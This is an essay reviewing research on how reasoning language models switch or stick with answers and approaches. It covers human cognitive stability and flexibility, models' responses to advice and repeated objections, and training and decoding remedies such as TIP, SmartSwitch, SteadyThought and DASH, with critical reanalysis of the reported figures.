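Psychologists call the ability to stay on a task despite distractions cognitive stability, and the ability to change tasks when needed cognitive flexibility. One common theory treats them as a trade-off and often describes it with an attractor model, in which the mind tends to settle into one of a few stable states. A simple version has one quantity, x, which is near 1 during one task and near −1 during another. It changes at the rate

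−x + tanh(gx + I),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1, I is a push from outside, and g is how strongly the current state reinforces itself. If g is above 1, the state persists until a strong enough push dislodges it. This table shows what happens with a distraction of strength 0.3 and a genuine signal to switch of strength 1.0, both invented:

| Setting g | Push needed to switch | Ignores the distraction | Responds to the signal |
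|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.21 | No | Yes |
| 2.0 | 0.53 | Yes | Yes |
| 3.0 | 1.30 | Yes | No |

Raising g always makes the state more stable and less flexible. The middle setting works only because the signal is stronger than the distraction. If their strengths overlapped, no value of g would separate them reliably.

Musslick, Bizyaeva and colleagues (2019), in *Stability-Flexibility Dilemma in Cognitive Control*, derived the trade-off between stability and flexibility from an attractor model. They also found that when people had to switch tasks more often, they shifted towards more flexible settings, though not by the ideal amount.

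*No Need to Choose* (Geddert and Egner, 2022) challenged the trade-off between stability and flexibility. In its experiments, a cue showed people which of two tasks to perform on each trial. Some items called for the same response in both tasks, while others called for conflicting responses. The slowdown on conflicting items measured stability, and the slowdown after a change of task measured flexibility. The experiments separately varied how often conflicts and changes of task occurred.

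People switched more easily when the task changed often and handled conflict better when it was frequent, and neither adjustment made the other ability worse. If a single setting controlled both abilities, frequent changes of task should also have made people more vulnerable to conflict. People therefore seem able to regulate the two independently, at least within the range that these tasks required.

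This suggests that the trade-off isn't necessary in people, just as simultaneous improvements in repair and spoil rates suggest that it isn't necessary in language models. But people had a cue for when to switch, while a reasoning model has to work out for itself whether its approach is failing, which is often the hardest part.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that language models can also be both stubborn and easily swayed (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*). In their main experiment, a model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received the question again, with advice supposedly from another language model, and gave a final answer.

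The researchers made up the adviser, so they could have its advice support the model's first answer, oppose it or be blank. They also gave the adviser an accuracy between 50% (chance in a two-way choice) and 100%. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the rest the text showed "xx" instead. The model has access to its earlier reply only through its context, so hiding the answer removes it completely, which nobody could do with a person.

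At both stages, the researchers measured confidence in the first answer from the probabilities of the two answer letters, rescaled to fit the model's accuracy on other questions. Most of the analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model that chose the right latitude about 76% of the time. It changed its answer at these rates:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
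| Blank | about 12% | 0% |
| Supporting | close to 0% | 0% |
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| **Average** | **32.5%** | **13.1%** |

The 12% figure follows from the others in its column. It mostly reflects random variation between samples, so never changing an answer after blank advice isn't a fault in itself. But seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21, although it provided no new evidence. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. Seeing the first answer also made the model much less likely to follow opposing advice.

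To judge how far confidence should move, they used Bayes' rule, which combines the model's initial confidence with the adviser's accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer B, but an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. Its confidence in B should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

The model should be less sure but keep its answer. Under this rule, it should switch only if its initial confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched far too readily:

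| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch below a confidence of | Usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that Gemma is too sensitive to advice. Advice from a source that is right half the time contains no information about a two-way choice, yet it usually made Gemma abandon answers it held with up to 77% confidence.

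### Is opposing advice special?

Kumaran and colleagues also compared changes in confidence with those that Bayes' rule requires. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as the rule requires, while supporting advice changed it 1.10 times as much. They conclude that the model gives too much weight to opposing advice but not to supporting advice.

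This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because confidence has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose a model counts all advice twice, whether the advice supports or opposes its answer. If it starts with 95% confidence and the adviser is 90% accurate, its confidence rises 1.12 times as far as it should after support and falls 2.80 times as far as it should after opposition. These ratios are close to the reported ones, even though the model treats both kinds of advice equally. If it starts with 80% confidence, the ratios are 1.14 and 1.53, so the size of the distortion depends on the mix of high- and low-confidence questions. There is strong evidence that Gemma overreacts to opposition, but weaker evidence that it treats support differently.

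Average confidence can hide both biases. Gemma 3 27B, a larger version, was overconfident by 0.144 when it saw its own answer and blank advice, and underconfident by 0.338 when its answer was hidden and the advice opposed it. When it saw its own answer and opposing advice, the two biases nearly cancelled, leaving an average error of 0.007. A researcher who tested only that condition might conclude that the model weighed the evidence well.

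The balance between the biases also differed between models. Showing Gemma 3 12B its first answer more than halved the rate at which it changed that answer after opposing advice. This hardly affected GPT-4o, which changed its answer 87.9% of the time when the answer was hidden and 83.8% when it was shown. A single scale from stubborn to easily swayed doesn't describe this behavior well, unless each change to the prompt moves the model along the scale. In the journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumaran and colleagues attribute the behavior to two competing mechanisms.

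### Explaining the choice-supportive bias

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the bias. One was that the model copies its first answer without reading the question again. To check this, they asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its right answer with a wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, so it was still reading the question.

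A visible answer might also outweigh knowledge that the model has to recall from training. One experiment tested this by using invented cities and listing all their latitudes in the prompt. The bias remained. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

Finally, they told the model that the first answer came from a different language model. The bias disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The researchers conclude that the model favors an answer because the model itself gave it. But the prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which could have made its answer less persuasive. Describing accuracy the same way for the model's own answer and the other model's answer would separate these explanations.

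The experiments reveal little about long reasoning because most of the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning trace. The only reasoning model with usable results was o1-preview, which answered 150 questions per condition. It changed its initial answer in 42.6% of cases when that answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to measure the model's confidence.

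The study doesn't give repair or spoil rates either. The advice contradicted right and wrong answers alike, whatever accuracy the researchers stated. A model that followed a "90% accurate" adviser would have been using the evidence it had, but would have changed most of its right answers to wrong ones.

### Repeated disagreement

Reasoning models usually resist unfounded objections better than older chat models, but some still waver a great deal. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. They then challenged each correct answer with eight rounds of objections that contained no real evidence, in random order, such as "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim that most people disagree, or a suggested wrong answer.

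The table groups their results for five of the models. "Unsettled" covers answers that changed between right and wrong at least three times.

| Model | Right at first | Ever abandoned | Abandoned, then recovered | Unsettled | Abandoned for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 (52%) | 175 | 140 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 (40%) | 121 | 94 | 45 |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 128 (20%) | 66 | 48 | 14 |
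| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 (6%) | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 30 (5%) | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Even the models that most often changed their answers rarely switched to a wrong one and kept it. Claude 4.5 did so in 32 of the 347 cases where it abandoned a right answer. It usually returned to the right answer or kept alternating, which looks more like indecision than persuasion.

The study challenged only right answers, so it measured how often models abandoned right answers but not how often they corrected wrong ones. A model that ignored every objection would get a perfect score, so the steadiest models may not have the best judgement. A fairer test would also challenge wrong answers, sometimes with good evidence, and check whether GPT-OSS-120B stayed as steady when it should have changed its mind.

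Li and colleagues also attribute some failures to "reasoning fatigue" and note that it closely tracks oscillation between answers. The two counts are identical for every model, and the definition of fatigue refers to oscillation, so the fatigue count isn't independent evidence that the models' reasoning deteriorated.

### Right reasoning, wrong answer

A model can change its answer without changing its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), by the same researchers, examined this, again using eight rounds of objections. In one example, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", the model worked through the question again in its trace and concluded that the answer was still C, but then answered D.

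The researchers used Qwen3-32B itself as the judge. In a separate step, it read each trace without the question or the correct answer and reported which option the trace supported. They then looked at the first time each right answer became wrong. On general-knowledge questions, the trace still supported the right answer in 50.7% of these cases with Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode on, and in 12.8% with it off.

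Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates this gap between trace and answer. The counts suggest a different emphasis:

| Qwen3-32B | First changes to a wrong answer | Reasoning still right | Reasoning wrong or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode on | 67 | 34 | 33 |
| Reasoning mode off | 179 | 23 | 156 |

Turning on the reasoning mode cut the number of cases with wrong or unclear reasoning by almost four-fifths, while cases with right reasoning rose only from 23 to 34. The percentage of cases with right reasoning therefore rose mainly because the mode prevented many of the other failures.

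The researchers also measured the probability of each answer letter just after the trace. When the trace was right but the answer was wrong, the correct letter was still the most probable in 84% of cases, with an average probability of 0.82. They infer that something later in the process overrode it. Some of these wrong answers may be due to chance. If the model sampled its answers, it would miss a letter with a probability of 0.82 about once in every six attempts, and an analysis of only the wrong answers would include those misses.

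The traces may also have been less clear than their labels suggest. GPT-4o gave the same label in 86 of 100 such cases, but found no clear conclusion in 13. When the researchers made the model rewrite its answers to match the traces, more answers became wrong than were corrected on both sets of multiple-choice questions, apparently because the traces discussed the user's wrong suggestion as well as the right option.

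Results from other models point in the same direction but involve few cases. GPT-OSS-20B's trace was still right in 9 of 17 first changes on a harder set of questions. With its built-in reasoning mode off, Gemma 4 31B's trace was still right in 2 of 9 first changes.

This is nearly the reverse of what Zhang and He found in people, whose confidence changed while their choices stayed the same. In both cases, the visible judgement and the final choice did not change together. The Qwen model would seem steady to someone reading its trace but easily swayed to someone who saw only its answers. The measurement account predicts this kind of disagreement.

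### Similar behavior, different causes

Kumaran and colleagues note that the choice-supportive bias depends, in people as in models, on believing that a choice was one's own. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence* (2025) found that models, like people, tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, though the models' confidence changes less with difficulty.

Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, compared language-model agents with 284 people and found that the agents' choice-supportive bias depended heavily on the prompt. The bias may also be weaker in larger models, and some agents evaluated better than the people did.

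Psychologists explain the human bias partly by the wish to avoid regret and the effort of keeping several possibilities in mind. Neither explanation clearly applies to a language model that receives the whole question again. The model may instead have learned from human writing that speakers usually defend what they have just said, in which case it would show the same bias without the human motives.

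People and models differ more clearly in how they respond to advice. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people usually give advice too little weight relative to their own opinion, while the models in Kumaran and colleagues' study gave opposing advice too much. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to defer to others, and they propose testing models without that training. If those models were less sensitive to opposing advice, the cause would be a kind of training that has no direct equivalent in people.

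The human research is therefore more useful as a source of experiments than as an explanation of model behavior. Researchers could adapt Geddert and Egner's design by separately varying how often a model's first answer is wrong and how often the objections to it are misleading. If the model learned to correct more wrong answers without also abandoning more right ones, it would be regulating the two kinds of change separately, whatever the mechanism.

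## Remedies for indecision

Most treatments for indecision make a model stay with an approach longer, either by changing how it picks its next word or by training it further. A treatment that reduces switching also prevents useful revisions unless it has a way to identify promising approaches.

### A penalty on switching

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term "underthinking", also proposed one of the simplest treatments. Before a model writes each token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability. Their thought-switching penalty (TIP) lowers the scores of tokens that typically begin a new approach, such as "alternatively". If such a token has the score z, the penalty changes it to

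z − α, if t < Ψ + β,

and leaves it at z otherwise. Here t is the current position in the trace, and Ψ is the position where the current approach began. The two settings are α, the strength of the penalty, and β, the number of tokens it lasts. The researchers chose α = 3 and β = 600, so for an approach that begins at token 2,000, the penalty ends at token 2,600.

Subtracting 3 from a token's score divides its odds by about 20. A 20% chance that "alternatively" comes next falls to 1.2%, a 50% chance to 4.7%, and a 90% chance to 31%, so a model that strongly favors switching can still switch early.

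| Model and test | Accuracy | With TIP | Switching words per trace | With TIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

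Accuracy rose every time, but larger reductions in switching didn't bring larger gains. The largest gain, 5.8 points, came with the smallest reduction (14%), while DeepSeek-R1 used 59% fewer switching words and gained one point. With 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, a one-point difference could easily be chance.

The settings may matter less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues picked them on 60 older AIME problems, where accuracy at α = 3 was 35.2%, 39.3%, 38.5%, 39.8% and 37.1% for β = 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700. This uneven pattern looks more like noise than a real optimum at 600. They did, however, choose the settings on different problems from the ones in the table.

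Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea didn't work. The prompt hardly changed how much the model switched between ideas, and accuracy was 72.4%. The thought-switching penalty (TIP) did combine well with self-consistency. With a vote over four traces per AIME problem, it raised QwQ's accuracy from 43.7% to 51.4%.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) suppressed reconsideration more heavily by blocking words such as "wait", "but" and "check" throughout the trace, a method they call NoWait. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B wrote 31% fewer tokens and stayed about as accurate. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason from another model's traces, lost more than 12 points of accuracy.

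Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, changed the model's internal activity instead of its words. They recorded that activity at the breaks between reasoning steps and calculated the average difference between steps that carry out the work and steps that recheck it or switch approach. Adding this difference at later breaks pushes the model towards carrying out the work. They also found that when certain words were penalized, models used other phrases, such as "let me double-check", more often to recheck or switch. But the least reflection didn't always give the best accuracy. *SEAL* identifies the types of step by keywords, and *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this includes unstable cases that dilute the signal.

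### Returning to an abandoned approach

SmartSwitch, the treatment that Zhang and colleagues built alongside their count of short approaches, intervenes only when the abandoned approach looks promising. It works while the model is writing:

1. The software watches for a phrase such as "alternatively".
2. A process reward model, which is a separate model that grades intermediate steps, scores the approach that the first model has just left.
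3. If the score is above 0.7, the software goes back to the end of that approach and inserts a prompt saying that the idea seems promising and deserves a thorough exploration.
4. The model continues from there. If the score is lower, the switch stands.

The software intervenes at most three times per problem. On AIME 2024, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% untreated, 31.3% with TIP and 40.0% with SmartSwitch. On AIME 2025, SmartSwitch raised the same model's score from 20.0% to 36.7%. When the researchers inserted the prompt at every switch, up to the same limit of three, the score was 18.9%. The prompt alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, and the choice of when to use it seems to matter a great deal.

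However, the results depend on the score threshold to a suspicious degree. The table gives each model's untreated accuracy on AIME 2024 and the change in points at four thresholds:

| Model | Untreated | Change at 0.68 | Change at 0.69 | Change at 0.70 | Change at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | +1.1 | +1.1 | +11.1 | +1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | −2.2 | −12.2 | +11.2 | −12.2 |
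| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | −3.0 | +0.3 | +7.0 | +0.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | −9.3 | −9.3 | +4.1 | −9.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | −6.2 | −6.2 | +7.2 | −6.2 |

All five models do best at exactly 0.70. Of the 15 scores at other thresholds, ten are below the untreated score, and the other five beat it by at most 1.1 points. Moving the threshold by 0.01 should change only a few decisions, so it's hard to see how it could lower a model's score by 23 points.

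The paper describes its scores as averages over 32 attempts, but every score with the intervention behind these changes equals a whole number of problems out of 30. A single attempt per problem would produce such scores, and each problem would then be worth 3.3 points. If the researchers also picked the threshold by looking at these scores, the reported gains are probably too high. The choice of reward model also made a large difference. Three others raised the smallest model's AIME 2025 accuracy to between 21.1% and 24.8%, well short of 36.7%. Selective intervention may still help, but probably by much less than reported.

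### Training a model to finish

*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) trained models to stay with promising approaches, so that no outside software has to intervene. Each model first wrote its usual response to each of 1,051 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

The researchers first had to find the switches, so they split each response into steps at the blank lines and looked for two signs. One is a phrase such as "alternatively" or "another approach" at the start of a step. The other is high entropy at the end of one step and again at the start of the next, which can catch switches without a standard phrase. In one geometry problem, for example, the model turned from angles to coordinates with the words "Let me think about the coordinates". For each model, the researchers used the lowest entropy threshold at which at least 80% of the detected switches in a sample were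 real changes of direction.

Next, they tested each approach by forcing the model to finish it. They gave the model only the question and that approach, and blocked words such as "wait", "but" and "however" until it answered. They kept the approach as promising if the answer was right and discarded it otherwise.

Each promising approach then gave one training pair. The preferred text is the forced continuation that reached the right answer, and the rejected text is everything the model originally wrote after leaving the approach. The four models each produced between 13,389 and 16,177 approaches, of which about 12–14% became pairs. The test misses some good approaches, which wastes data but doesn't add wrong pairs. Another model rated about 8% of a sample of the discarded approaches as potentially viable. Since the discarded approaches outnumber the pairs about seven to one, this suggests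 that the test misses roughly a third of all viable approaches.

### The SteadyThought loss

Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

−E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | Q, T) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | Q, T) − γ ) ]

- **Q** and **T** are the question and the promising approach, which both texts in the pair follow.
- **y_w** is the preferred continuation and **y_l** the rejected one. |y_w| and |y_l| are their lengths in tokens.
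- **log π(y | Q, T)** is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole continuation y. Dividing it by the length gives an average per token.
- **β** sets how strongly differences between the two averages count. It has nothing to do with the β in TIP.
- **γ** is a margin by which the preferred text has to lead.
- **σ** turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and −log makes the loss small when that number is close to 1. **E** is the average over all pairs.

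The smallest model used β = 2 and γ = 1. Suppose the preferred text starts with an average log probability of −0.5 per token and the rejected text with −0.4. The value inside σ is 2(−0.5) − 2(−0.4) − 1 = −1.2, and the loss is 1.46. If training moves the averages to −0.3 and −0.9, the value becomes 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.60.

Dividing by length matters because the preferred text is usually much shorter. Training the smallest model on the same pairs with DPO, a common method that doesn't divide by length, left its MATH-500 responses about as long as before. The rejected text matters too. Training this model only to imitate the preferred continuations made its responses 39% shorter, but its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 27.5% to 20.8%.

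### SteadyThought results

The averages below cover MATH-500, AIME 2024, GSM8K and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. All the training problems were mathematical, so the coding results show how well the training carries over.

| Model | Tokens saved | Accuracy gain | Tokens saved on code | Accuracy on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30.0% | 1.85 points | 23.8% | 30.3% → 33.2% |
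| Qwen3-8B | 34.5% | 4.00 points | 20.8% | 71.8% → 83.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.3% | 2.30 points | 21.0% | 70.1% → 74.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.4% | 2.93 points | 15.9% | 82.6% → 85.9% |

The models also switched less on problems they had solved both before and after training, so the reduction in tokens doesn't come only from failed traces. The training did more than suppress a list of English words, since on a Chinese mathematics test the two smaller models wrote 38% and 58% fewer tokens and became slightly more accurate.

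The accuracy gains are harder to interpret than the savings. Code accounts for more than two-thirds of Qwen3-8B's average gain, and other treatments produced a similar jump on code. TIP raised that model's coding accuracy by 9.3 points while changing its response length by less than 1%. Perhaps the untreated score was unusually low.

The limit of 14,336 tokens per response probably contributed as well. In one example from the paper, Qwen3-8B found the right values but kept checking them until it ran out of tokens without giving an answer. After training, it answered correctly in 7,413 tokens. Training helped, but a higher limit might also have let the original model reach an answer. In the NoWait study, which allowed 32,768 tokens, untreated Qwen3-32B scored 81.3% on AIME 2024. With the lower limit, Peng and colleagues measured 67.1% before training and 73.8% after it. Some of the gain may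 therefore come from finishing in time rather than from choosing better approaches.

The reduction in tokens also depends on the entropy threshold. Qwen3-8B wrote 55% fewer tokens on MATH-500 with the chosen threshold of 1.3, but only 27% fewer at 1.0 and 25% fewer at 1.6. Accuracy hardly changed.

### What the pairs leave out

Every training pair comes from the top row of the four-way table of staying and leaving, where staying with the current approach would have led to the right answer. None shows a model leaving a hopeless approach and succeeding with another, so the pairs don't directly teach a model when to leave. A model could satisfy all of them by becoming less likely to switch, whether or not its current approach is right.

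A successful switch can even count as a mistake in these pairs, because the procedure doesn't require the original response to be wrong. If a model left a workable approach and solved the problem another way, that solution could still become the rejected text. This makes sense for saving tokens, but the model gets no credit for a switch that worked.

The discarded approaches could fill the gap. If forcing the model to stay with an approach led to a wrong answer and the original switch led to a right one, the same two texts would form a pair with the preference reversed, favoring the switch. Peng and colleagues didn't train on such pairs, but in a separate test, models given a wrong first approach recovered at least as often after training as before.

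### Credit for parts of a trace

In July 2026, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, took a different route, using reinforcement learning that rewards some changes of answer and penalizes others. Their method, DASH, modifies a common training procedure called GRPO. In GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, 16 in this study, and each attempt receives a score called an advantage:

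(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, that advantage is about 1.7 for each right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. If a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, training therefore discourages the reasoning that produced the answer as much as the later reasoning that led the model away from it.

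DASH divides the trace wherever the model states an answer, for example with "the answer is", and compares each stated answer with the correct one. Suppose the correct answer is 60, and a trace states 70, then 60, then 60 again, and finally 70. If |A| is the size of the advantage, the tokens in each part receive the following credit:

| Part of the trace | Credit per token |
|---|---|
| Beginning to the first 70 | Slightly positive |
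| 70 to 60 | \|A\| |
| 60 to 60 | Positive, but smaller |
| 60 to the final 70 | −\|A\| at first, growing to −3\|A\| |

The model thus gets full credit for correcting itself and less for confirming an answer it already had. The penalty for a wrong answer grows with the length of the reasoning that leads to it. DASH also gives partial reward to a trace that reached the right answer and then abandoned it, and the reward is larger if the model wrote little afterwards.

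Unlike the SteadyThought pairs, these rules cover the whole four-way table. They also penalize defending a wrong answer, because that leads to another wrong answer. But DASH can only compare stated answers, so it can't assess cases where a model drops a promising approach before producing one, which is the behavior that "underthinking" originally described. SteadyThought can test such an approach because it forces the model to finish.

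Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, a small open model from Nvidia, and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. They tried DASH with GRPO and with DR-GRPO, a variant that removes a bias related to response length.

| Training | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.65% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 56.95% | 61.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.48% | 62.1% | 47.2% |
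| DR-GRPO | 58.13% | 62.2% | 50.3% |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 59.45% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

The average gains are 0.5 and 1.3 points. DR-GRPO alone scored highest on AIME 2025, and adding DASH lowered its score by 2.8 points, contrary to the paper's conclusion that DASH had the best accuracy there. The gain with GRPO depends on all four of DASH's main components, since removing any one left the average below that of plain GRPO. Two larger models gained more, with OLMO-3 improving by 1.5 points and Phi-4-reasoning-plus by 4.1.

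The traces changed more clearly than the scores. Compared with DR-GRPO alone, adding DASH reduced explicit changes of approach by 41%, from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace, although the responses were about the same length. Phrases marking a contradiction, such as "can't be right", became 13% more common. Lee and colleagues interpret this as better error-checking. This interpretation fits the AIME 2024 results, where such phrases and accuracy both increased, but on AIME 2025 the phrases became a third more common while accuracy fell.

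Rewarding correction can also weaken the incentive to get the first answer right, a side effect that *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) describes in a study of video questions. Suppose training rewards only the final answer, and the model repairs a wrong first answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability s. A right first answer then earns the reward with probability 1 − s and a wrong one with probability r, so being right at first raises the chance of a reward by only 1 − r − s. With r = 0.5 and s = 0.1, that is 0.4, and it shrinks as the model gets better at repair. In the experiments, this kind of training made reflection more useful, but the accuracy of first answers stayed flat.

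### General and selective treatments

TIP, NoWait and SEAL's steering discourage switching whether or not the current approach is good. They probably lower the repair rate as well as the spoil rate, so whether they help depends on how often the model's switches were useful. SmartSwitch, SteadyThought and DASH try to separate good switches from bad ones. SmartSwitch uses a reward model to do this during the trace. The other two use the correct answer during training, after which the model has to tell good switches from bad without it.

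Peng and colleagues compared four of these treatments on the same models and benchmarks. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in points, with the change in tokens in brackets.

| Treatment | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoWait | −2.98 (−42.4%) | +0.87 (−22.2%) | −3.85 (−25.5%) | +0.80 (−17.7%) |
| SEAL | −1.13 (−20.8%) | +2.35 (−9.2%) | +1.07 (−1.7%) | +2.75 (−10.0%) |
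| TIP | +0.50 (−1.3%) | +1.75 (−1.2%) | +1.20 (−0.1%) | +0.05 (+0.8%) |
| SteadyThought | +1.85 (−30.0%) | +4.00 (−34.5%) | +2.30 (−19.3%) | +2.93 (−20.4%) |

NoWait saved many tokens but risked lowering accuracy, especially for the two distilled R1 models. TIP was safer but had little effect. SteadyThought had the best accuracy on all four models, but on Qwen3-32B it beat *SEAL*'s non-selective steering by only 0.18 points. The difference was much larger outside mathematics and code. On three tests of story-based, commonsense and medical reasoning, *SEAL*'s steering cut Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 72.8% to 35.5%, while SteadyThought raised it to 74.2%.

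SteadyThought's advantage may come from training rather than from selecting promising approaches, because it is the only one of the four remedies that trains the model. To test this, researchers could train another copy on all the forced continuations, including those that reached a wrong answer. If that copy did just as well, the benefit would come from switching less, and selecting promising approaches would be unnecessary.

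## Remedies for overcommitment, and their side effects

A model can commit to an approach in its first few words, before it has done any work that might reveal a mistake. Some remedies for overcommitment widen the range of openings a model tries, while others teach it to recover after a bad opening. Either kind could make the model abandon good approaches too.

### Coverage over many attempts

Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, this chance is

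1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose model A has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Model B is better on a single attempt (50% against 30%), but with eight attempts model A solves 94% of problems and model B still solves 50%.

More attempts don't help model B because it repeats the same failure each time, so a vote would only confirm the error. Parallel reasoning has the same limit. *OPE* (2026) finds that extra paths add little information once they overlap, and *Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025) describes errors in which one wrong plan spreads through many branches.

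Training for reasoning often makes a model more like B. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the loss of coverage to "forks in the road" in the training data, where several continuations look possible and the example solution takes one without explaining why.

Researchers built a puzzle with one fork, where a starting variable feeds two chains of equations and only one chain leads to the variable in the question. The example solutions work forward from the start, so the choice of chain comes at the first step. As Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B trained on these solutions, their single-attempt accuracy kept rising, but the share of puzzles they solved at least once in many attempts rose and then fell. By the end, the models were highly confident at the fork even when they had picked the wrong chain. Listing the same equations in a different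 order could change their choice.

When the solutions worked backwards from the target, there was no fork and coverage stayed nearly perfect. Because working backwards also changes the calculation, the researchers ran a control that kept the forward order but added a line before the first step listing the variables the target depends on. Both models then solved nearly every problem within eight attempts. That line contains the search that the original solutions left out, so the models learned to choose a chain instead of guessing.

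The arrangement of the examples also matters. The researchers trained models on grade-school problems with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. Coverage eventually fell sharply when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but only slightly when each came with both, although the overall mix was the same.

### Opening words

Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces wrote long traces with a lot of rechecking when the first word was "Okay" or "Alright", while other openings led to short, direct ones. Across several mathematics benchmarks, the choice of opening changed accuracy by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

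Starting with "Okay" corrected the answer in one of their examples and made it wrong in another. Asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, a distilled 8-billion-parameter model answered 116 by default, but correctly answered 146 when its trace had to start with "Okay". Asked for the capital of Greece, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered Athens when it started with "The", but reasoned at length and settled on Thessaloniki when it started with "Okay". Across the wider sets of questions, longer reasoning also helped on unusual arithmetic and hurt on capitals.

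To restore coverage, the researchers started each attempt with a first token drawn at random from the eight most probable ones. They tested this on GSM8K with the same two small models. Late in training, this method gave clearly better coverage than default sampling, which suggests that the models could still use approaches they had mostly stopped trying.

By the time coverage loss was a problem, raising the sampling temperature, which makes every token more random, worked almost as well as varying only the opening. After one pass through the training data, Qwen solved 73% of problems within eight attempts with varied openings and 62% with a higher temperature. After eight passes, the figures were 73% and 72%. For both models, varied openings then led the better of two temperatures by at most two percentage points.

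### Openings lost in reinforcement learning

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied the same loss in Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution, so they could measure exactly how many a model had stopped finding. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning and tested it on 150 new problems.

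| Training step | Right on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

At step 275, the model could no longer solve 33 problems that it could solve at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each. But it could often complete a solution from an opening it no longer chose. The researchers tested 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275, supplying only the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". The step 275 model then completed a solution 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the step 50 model.

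In Countdown, the first operation is a large part of the solution, and the solver supplied only openings that could work. Much more reasoning follows the first calculation in GSM8K and MATH-500. When attempts began with a calculation that a larger trained model no longer chose by itself, the model still completed 85.0% of them on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH-500.

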